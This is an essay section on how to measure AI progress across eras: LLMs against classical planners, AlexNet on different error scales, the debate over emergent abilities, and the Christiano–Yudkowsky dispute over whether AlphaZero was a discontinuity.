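Automated planning provides the best modern evidence that symbolic and neural systems can take the same test. A classical planner receives a formal list of possible actions, a starting situation and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. In a delivery problem, the plan might be to load a package onto a truck, drive to another city and unload. Planners are symbolic AI in the strict sense, and one of their standard problems, Blocksworld, descends from the toy blocks that symbolic programs manipulated around 1970. A language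 model can read the same formal description as text and write a plan, and a separate program can check whether every step is legal.

For several years language models were bad at planning. PlanBench, a common test, has Blocksworld problems with at most five blocks and solutions of at most 16 steps, and researchers used results on such small problems to argue that language models can't plan. In mid-2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* compared nine language models with Fast Downward, a well-known planner, and found that even the best language model did not plan robustly.

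Newer models have overturned this. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The problems were far harder than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld and some solutions of more than 1,000 steps. Any valid plan counted, however long. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, slightly more than the 234 solved by Scorpion Maidu, a planner that won one of the competition's tracks.

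The totals hide large differences between domains. For each domain, the last column of the table below shows how far ahead of the planner the language model would be if that domain were the only test linking them, assuming a slope of 0.1.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Model's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 37 |
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 5 |
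| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 21 | 25 | 4 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | −3 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | −6 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 31 | 16 | −14 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | No upper limit |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | No lower limit |
| All 360 problems | 234 | 245 | 1 |

The model is ahead in four of the eight domains and behind in the other four, and the gap between Childsnack and Rovers is too large to be chance. If planning were a single ability, the lead would be roughly the same in every domain. The overall lead of one point averages big wins and big losses, so it depends on which domains the organisers chose. A shared test removes the arbitrary constant, but when systems have such different strengths, each test gives a different constant.

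Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every meaningful name in the problems with a random string, so that "truck" and "drive" became gibberish. A planner ignores the names, so its results stay the same. GPT-5 fell from 205 solved problems to 152, DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93, and GPT-4.1 from 20 to none. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 245 to 231. Linking assumes that a test is equally hard for every system, but renaming made the problems harder for most of these models and not for the planners.

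The renaming also helps address the suspicion that the models had seen similar problems in training. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified four of the domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, from their structure alone. It never identified the other four, yet it solved only seven fewer problems there than before the renaming, out of 141. So memory of familiar domains can't explain most of its success.

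The comparison is much more one-sided when it covers computing resources. The planners ran on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and usually finished within seconds, though they were allowed half an hour. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips to run. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the models use orders of magnitude more energy than the planners, and they note that planners keep a decisive advantage in finding the shortest plan. A measure of problems solved per unit of energy would still put symbolic planning far ahead in 2026.

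This comparison links two methods but not two eras, because its planners are modern programs with decades of improvements behind them. An early planner would presumably have failed on 477 blocks. To extend the link back to the 1970s, researchers would need to run planners from several dates on problems of increasing size, so that each planner and the next were tested on some of the same moderately difficult problems. Blocksworld suits this well because anyone can generate problems with any number of blocks under the same rules. The result would be a long series like the one for chess, but it would measure only planning.

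### Looking for AI's lumen

Some other technologies have changed completely but can still be measured in one unit. The lumen measures how much visible light a source gives off. A candle gives off about 12 lumens and a 100-watt incandescent bulb about 1,600, so the bulb gives as much light as about 130 candles, even though one burns wax and the other heats a wire. In the 1990s the economist William Nordhaus used this unit to track the price of light from Babylonian oil lamps to fluorescent bulbs. He later tracked computing in a similar way, comparing the speed and cost of standard calculations from hand arithmetic to electronic computers.

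These series span changes in technology as large as the one from rules to neural networks. In the language of linking, all lamps can be given the same test, because anyone can measure a candle and a bulb with the same light meter. No lamp scores zero just because it was built to give a different kind of light. A unit can also leave a lot out and still be useful. The lumen doesn't measure smoke, colour or the risk of fire, but the price of light is still worth knowing because most people buy lamps mainly to see by.

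AI has units like this for particular jobs, such as the share of words a program transcribes correctly from a fixed set of recordings, or the share of planning problems it solves. The cost of configuring a computer correctly would be another. If Digital's old orders and parts catalogues survive, somebody could give a sample of them to a language model and compare its cost per correct order with that of XCON and of the staff who did the job before. That would put a symbolic program, a neural network and human workers on one scale.

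AI as a whole has no single unit of output comparable to the lumen for light, because people want different things from it. A correct order, a legal plan and a good translation are different products, and adding them up requires weights, just as combining the light and heat from a fire would. Many of the services people now want from language models, such as discussing any subject the user raises, were also not for sale from any machine in 1985, so a price series for them can only begin with deep learning.

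## Whether deep learning was a jump, and how the measure decides

A task with a fixed unit can show how much better one system is than another, but people may still disagree about whether AI improved gradually or in a leap. For deep learning, the argument has centred on AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet contest and the victories of DeepMind's Go programs a few years later. In both cases, old and new programs did the same task, so their scores can be compared without linking separate tests. The disagreement is about how to turn those scores into a rate of progress.

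### AlexNet on three scales

In the ImageNet contest, a program guessed five labels for each photograph and was marked wrong if none of them was correct. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) gives the best error rates as 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012, when AlexNet won. The older entries described each image with features that researchers had designed by hand and then trained a statistical classifier on them, so they weren't symbolic AI either.

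AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* sizes the jump in years of earlier progress. The error had fallen by 2.4 points in the year before AlexNet and fell by 9.4 points in AlexNet's year, so

jump = 9.4 ÷ 2.4 − 1 ≈ 3 years.

But error rates probably don't fall in a straight line, because each percentage point is harder to remove than the last. AI Impacts therefore repeated the calculation on two other scales. One is the logarithm of the error rate, where every halving counts the same. The other is its reciprocal, the number of photographs a program labels for each mistake.

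| Scale | Gain, 2010–2011 | Gain, 2011–2012 | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, in points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3 years |
| Halvings of the error | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4 years |
| Photographs per mistake | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6 years |

The same three error rates give a jump of three, four or six years, depending on the scale. The logarithm of the odds, which item response theory uses, gives a little under four. All of these are under AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The reciprocal of the cube of the error rate gives 11 years, which passes the threshold, but it is hard to think of a reason to use that scale.

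The trend before AlexNet is a bigger problem than the choice of scale, because it is based on only two contests. AI Impacts calls its shape "entirely ambiguous". If the best error rate in 2011 had been 27.3% instead of 25.8%, AlexNet would have been 11 years ahead of the trend in raw error. If it had been 23%, AlexNet would have been about three months ahead.

Differences of that size were quite possible. Only four teams entered in 2011, and the 2010 winner wasn't among them. The 2011 winner, a team from Xerox, had cut its error from 33.6% to 25.8% in a year, more than three times as fast as the record fell. In 2012 the team's error rose to 27.1%. The organisers had changed the categories between the contests, so the 2012 photographs may have been slightly harder. Russakovsky and colleagues think the results are still comparable because the number of categories and images stayed about the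 same.

ImageNet's official results (2012) also list a version of AlexNet that used extra training images and had an error rate of 15.3%. Counting that version raises the largest of the three estimates from six years to seven.

Later contests add information that nobody had in 2012. The last two rows of this table come from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Contest | Best error | Fall in points | Fall in per cent | Photographs per mistake |
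|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | – | 3.5 |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% | 3.9 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% | 6.1 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% | 8.5 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% | 14.9 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.1 | 47% | 28 |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 1.3 in two years | 37% in two years | 44 |

When the fall in error is measured in percentage points, AlexNet's year, 2012, stands out from all the others. When it is measured as a percentage of the previous year's error, 2012 looks more like the first year of a faster trend, because the error fell by an average of 33% a year over the next five years. The number of photographs per mistake rose more in every later contest in the table than it did in AlexNet's. Russakovsky and colleagues call 2012 a "turning point" and also report a "steady reduction" in error every year, and both descriptions are fair.

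The percentage scale gives the most natural reading, that deep learning changed the rate of progress more than it raised the level all at once. The change in rate was still large, with error falling more than four times as fast after 2012 on the logarithmic scale. Some of the speedup came from more people taking part. The 2013 contest had 24 teams and the 2014 contest had 36, compared with 21 in the three contests before 2013 combined.

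### How to straighten any curve

Any series of rising records can be turned into a straight line by scoring each error rate as the year in which a program first reached it. An error of 28.2% becomes 2010, 25.8% becomes 2011, 16.4% becomes 2012, and so on. The record then rises by one unit a year, and AlexNet is exactly on trend. Adding 100 to the score for 16.4% and for every lower error rate keeps the programs in the same order but puts AlexNet 100 years ahead of trend.

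So calling progress smooth or sudden means very little unless the scale is chosen for some reason other than to make the trend a straight line. There are a few ways to choose a scale on other grounds.

One way to choose a measure is to ask what a user loses by each mistake. A company that pays people to correct wrong labels saves money in proportion to the percentage points of error removed, so for this company AlexNet was three years early. Another company may have to stop a machine whenever it mislabels a photograph, and may care how many photographs it can process between stops. For that company AlexNet was six years early, though both companies have read the data correctly.

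Another way is to use a scale that also predicts results outside the series, as Elo points do for players who have never met.

A scale can also be tested on later data. Suppose somebody in 2012 had raised each error rate to the power of 7.6. The result falls by the same amount from 2010 to 2011 as from 2011 to 2012, so on this scale AlexNet was no jump. But in the 2013 contest the result fell only 3% as much, which put the next point off the straight line. With three points and a free choice of exponent, a good fit is nearly guaranteed. A simple formula that keeps thirty years of results on a line, as Elo does for chess programs, is much less likely to fit by luck.

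The choice of trend curve can matter a lot even in a long series, such as AI Impacts' data on the Royal Navy's largest battleships from 1637 to 1876. Using the usual choice between linear and exponential growth, AI Impacts found eleven moderate discontinuities in the ships' tonnage and six in their weight, but it found none using a hyperbola, a curve that keeps getting steeper. The Great Eastern, an enormous civilian ship, was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend but 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one. The hyperbola fits the past better, but it can't fully describe shipbuilding because it implies infinitely large ships at a finite date.

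### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

The same dispute has come up within deep learning. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They plotted test scores against training compute and found that on many tasks, scores stayed close to chance over a wide range of compute and then climbed steeply.

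In arithmetic, the simplest case, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of two- and three-digit problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations. For Google's LaMDA models, the threshold was about 10²³. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with around 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did substantially better.

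A flat stretch like this can mislead researchers about what a method can do. GPT-3 failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its design or the way they had trained it might be to blame. Google later trained PaLM, which has the same general design, with several times as much compute, and PaLM passed the test.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, blamed the scoring. Most of the arithmetic tests counted an answer only if every digit was right. As Stanford HAI, a university institute, explains, such a test treats an answer that is off by one digit as no better than one that is off by a billion. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and the digits are independent, its chance of getting all k digits right is pᵏ:

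| Chance for each digit | Whole answer, 5 digits | Whole answer, 10 digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

Someone who looked only at the ten-digit column would see almost no change while accuracy on single digits rose from 50% to 70%, and then a rapid climb. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same answers with measures that give partial credit, most of the sudden jumps became gradual gains. Nobody had reported emergent abilities in image models, whose developers use more lenient measures, but Schaeffer and colleagues made them appear there too by using stricter scoring.

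A pass mark has an even stronger effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a test that reports only whether a hidden score is above some threshold. The hidden score rises steadily with the logarithm of a model's size, but the reported result goes from 0 to 1 at a single point. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves more generally that a jump in a thresholded score doesn't imply a jump in what it measures. In its experiments on trained models, scores jumped when they required several parts of an answer to be right together, but rose gradually when they covered a single part.

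Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the criticism. On six of their tasks they measured the probability a model gave to the correct answer, which improved in small models even while the ordinary score was flat. But they didn't think the scoring method explained everything, because similar curves appeared on tasks where the model only picks from a few options, so no long answer has to be perfect.

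The best evidence for their side comes from Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They tested models at many stages of training on multiple-choice exams, and scored them by accuracy, by the probability given to the right option, and by the squared error of all the probabilities. They compared each score with the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. Accuracy and the other two scores, which are continuous, all began to improve only once the loss fell below the same level.

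But that is a bend in the curve, meaning the rate of progress changed. A model just past the tipping point is only slightly better than one just before it.

Other criticisms concern how Schaeffer and colleagues decided what counted as a jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four hypothetical models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The emergence score that Schaeffer and colleagues used divides the whole rise, 85 points, by the median step, 10 points. The result, 8.5, is below the threshold for a jump, although most people would call the last step one. The survey also finds that on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, the discontinuity remains when the measure is changed.

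More detailed measurement may eventually settle particular cases. A test of 100 questions can't distinguish a model that succeeds once in ten thousand attempts from one that never succeeds. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) used a much finer evaluation and fitted curves to tasks that had seemed emergent. The paper says that fitting these curves is easier than predicting them, and that it had not yet predicted them. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes on several continuous measures at once, including the length of the words a model produces and the variety of its vocabulary. Agreement between different measures is better evidence than any one curve, because a poor choice of scale is unlikely to put a break in the same place on all of them. But the result may not hold for models larger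 than the small ones tested.

A jump that comes entirely from the scoring can still matter. An accountant can't use a total with only nine of its ten digits correct, so for the accountant the ability really does appear quickly. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes a similar point, that the argument is also about what a measure shows about mastery of the task. Per-digit accuracy is more useful for forecasting when the ability will appear, because it was already rising while the whole-answer score was still zero.

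These curves also have compute on the horizontal axis, whereas a history of AI tracks change over time. A steep climb between two model sizes could take a week or five years, depending on how soon somebody pays for the larger model.

### How far ahead of its time was AlphaZero?

Go programs were at amateur level in 2012. In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its successors, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, were much stronger. Many people saw this as a clear case of deep learning causing a sudden advance.

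In a September 2021 exchange that he and colleagues published, Christiano argued that Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump. He started from a graph in Grace's study of six domains, which showed that Go programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980. A stone is the unit of handicap in Go. The weaker player starts with extra stones on the board, and the number needed for an even game measures the difference in strength.

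By DeepMind's figures, the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the best program of 2012, with about one of those stones coming from faster hardware. The trend predicted four stones over that period, so AlphaGo was close to schedule. AlphaZero was about eight stones stronger than that AlphaGo, according to figures Christiano took from DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo Zero. That put it seven to ten stones ahead of the trend, and he attributed about three of those stones to computing power. He first estimated that this was six years ahead of schedule, then settled on about five.

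Yudkowsky distrusted handicap stones as a unit. He asked what the chess graph would look like if people measured it in pawn handicaps. He also thought stones might compress the differences between very strong players, and he wouldn't have been shocked to learn that even a perfect player couldn't give Lee Sedol nine stones and win. He considered Elo the obvious measure, and worried that anyone who went back and recalculated in stones had searched, with hindsight, for a measure that made the advance look predictable.

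Christiano answered that by "stone" he meant a fixed difference in Elo, the one that equals a stone among amateurs. He then did the calculation in Elo points. DeepMind counted 230 points to a stone. Programs had gained about 200 points a year, and DeepMind put AlphaZero about 3,200 points above the 2012 program, so

3,200 ÷ 200 − 5 = 11 years ahead of schedule.

He subtracted at least two years for hardware, and some more because games between versions of the same program exaggerate differences at the top. This left seven to nine years. In a later edit he wrote that his best guess was probably ten years, and he agreed that this was "just a lot bigger than 5".

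| | In stones | In Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Gain since 2012 | 12–13 | 3,200 (about 14 stones) |
| Earlier gain per year | 1 | 200 (about 0.9 stones) |
| Ahead of trend | 7–10 years | 11 years |
| Allowance for hardware | About 3 years | At least 2 years |
| Christiano's estimate | About 5 years | 7–9 years, then 10 |

The estimate rose because the second calculation used a slightly larger total gain, a slightly slower earlier trend and a smaller allowance for hardware. Each of these changes is small enough to pass as rounding, but together they moved AlphaZero from half of AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity to the threshold itself. The change of unit can't have caused the difference by itself. If a stone is always 230 points, converting one into the other multiplies every gain by the same number, which leaves the estimate in years unchanged.

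Christiano replied to the charge of hindsight that the Go graph dated from 2014, before anybody knew about AlphaGo. That answers the charge for the trend line, since nobody could have drawn it to make AlphaGo look ordinary. It doesn't cover the decisions he made in 2021, such as which programs to compare and how many years to subtract for hardware.

It is hard to tell how much of AlphaGo's strength came from its hardware. *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, which Brundage wrote the day before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, reports that the largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips, far more than any earlier Go program he could find. The smallest version, which ran on 48 processors and one graphics chip, was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, the leading programs in DeepMind's comparison, and a newer version of Zen may have caught up with it by then. Hardware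 alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 Elo points to well over 3,000, roughly the difference between an amateur and a professional.

At Christiano's rate of 200 points a year, that range equals at least four years of progress. Those years count when the question is when a machine would beat the champion, but they should be subtracted when the question is how much researchers learned, because another laboratory could in principle have rented the same number of chips.

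Brundage thought people should also adjust for effort. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people, while one or two worked on Facebook's Go program. He also pointed out that timing affects how sudden a project's progress looks. If DeepMind had waited ten or twenty years and then used the same method on the hardware available by then, the program might have gone from amateur to superhuman in a single step.

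Forecasts made before AlphaGo disagreed. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in Go programs and predicted that they would pass the best humans in four years, which was one year off. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, thought it would take another decade. Brundage preferred Yamashita's extrapolation to Coulom's intuition, but he admitted that progress had slowed after 2011 and that repeating the extrapolation a year before AlphaGo would probably have given a later date.

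### Smooth graphs and the hindsight problem

The argument about Go was part of a wider one. Christiano thinks AI will probably develop like computers, aeroplanes or solar panels, which improved fairly steadily once many people were working on them. Yudkowsky suspects that people who like smooth graphs can always find some industry with a smooth graph for some measure.

Christiano denied that he had cherry-picked his examples, saying that people had looked at every case they could find. He asked for technologies other than nuclear weapons that had the kind of sudden impact Yudkowsky expected from AI. Yudkowsky replied that one could explain away the atomic bomb too, because it might not look like a jump if one plotted destruction against the whole arms industry's spending instead of measuring destruction per bomb.

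Christiano partly accepted this. The Manhattan Project took years and cost tens of billions of dollars. He thought that after a few more years and tens of billions more, the bomb was a significant but not insane improvement in destruction per dollar. AI Impacts similarly found that nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but found no clear evidence that they were any progress in cost-effectiveness. Military planners in 1945 still had good reason to care about energy per weight, because a single aircraft could now destroy a city.

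In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander illustrates Yudkowsky's point with an imaginary AI whose "effective IQ" starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about a modest improvement on some benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. Researchers later find the right measure and discover that the AI had been improving at the same rate all along.

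Ordinary IQ has no true zero, so tripling it is meaningless, but the example works with any quantity that grows by a constant factor. It makes smoothness much less reassuring than it sounds, because the curve was steady but nobody in the story knew about it in time to use it, and what people cared about changed abruptly. Yudkowsky raised a similar issue about real systems when he asked Christiano how he would measure the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and whether that measure would capture the change in quality that many people felt.

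On the other hand, if any smooth graph may be the product of hindsight, no graph can count against Yudkowsky's view. Christiano complained that he couldn't get predictions from the view for the years before the end. Yudkowsky did tentatively guess that the chess curve would jump for Deep Blue, flatten, and jump again for AlphaZero and its relatives. The public ratings show nothing like the second jump, but he had said he held no strong opinion, so this counts only slightly against him.

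### How often other technologies jump

Base rates can help when two people choose different examples. AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology and found that 20 of the trends had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of a hundred years or more. Many of these discontinuities came from sparse data. AI Impacts judged that ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph cables and nuclear weapons, had clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of a well-formed trend. Large jumps therefore happen in more places than Christiano's challenge suggested, though few of the ten had a comparably large economic impact.

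The sample isn't random, because the researchers looked for cases that seemed likely to contain a jump and offered a bounty for suggestions. They therefore regard their figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. But they followed some trends for only short periods and may have missed jumps outside them, which could make the figures too low.

The base rate also depends on what one counts. About 32% of the trends had a large, clear jump at some time, but many of the trends run for centuries, and the average rate was about one such jump per trend per thousand years. A forecaster should therefore start from about a 1% chance of a jump in a particular decade, and a much higher chance that a technology will ever jump. Although rare, these jumps accounted for 14% of all progress in the average trend.

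The kind of measure made a large difference:

| Kind of measure | Trends | With a jump of 10 years or more | With a jump of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products, such as height | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical features, such as particle energy | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Approximations of a product's purpose | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Measures that came closer to what people wanted from a product jumped less often than single features did. This fits Christiano's expectation that usefulness grows more steadily than other properties. But six trends is a very small sample, and the researchers had to decide which measure belonged in which group.

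A small change in definition can greatly change the result for a single case. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, but 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest freestanding structure in existence at the time. The first transatlantic cable was 2,085 years ahead of trend for a short message, but it was so slow that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

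Only two of the areas, image recognition and chess, concerned AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. Two cases are too few to establish a base rate for AI. Researchers had also been competing openly on both measures, which should make surprises less likely.

### What choosing the measure in advance would require

Researchers can rule out hindsight by writing down the measure before the results come in. For an image contest, they would have to specify not just "error rate" but also whether a program gets one guess or five, whether it may use outside training data, how much hardware it may use, and whether the test photographs will stay the same. Russakovsky and colleagues found that programs ranked in the same order whether they were scored on one guess, on five, or by how serious each confusion was. That is reassuring about who won, but the gaps between programs can change even when their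 order does not.

One would also have to fix the scale, for a reason that doesn't depend on the shape of the curve, and the size of gain that will count as a jump. The rule for extending the old trend would need fixing too, including how many years of earlier results it uses and when an exponential replaces a straight line. Someone who leaves any of these open can choose among several answers later, as the AlexNet figures of three, four and six years show.

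Registering a measure isn't a reliable safeguard if the forecaster quietly registers twenty. Among twenty noisy series, one is likely to jump by chance and several will look smooth. The forecaster would have to report all of them or say beforehand how to combine them. *From Approximation to Emergence* applies a similar standard to claims about emergent abilities, treating them as more credible if they hold up under a different measure, a different prompt and an examination of different parts of the test.

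It is too late to register a measure in advance for past progress. The nearest substitute is a series that somebody was already keeping for another purpose, on the scale they used when they published it, such as the Swedish chess ratings or Grace's Go graph. Very few such series run from the symbolic era into deep learning, and most of those are about games. The ImageNet contest can't provide one, because a careful forecaster at the end of 2011 would have had only two results, from different teams and on different categories of photograph, and so no trend yet against which to identify a jump.
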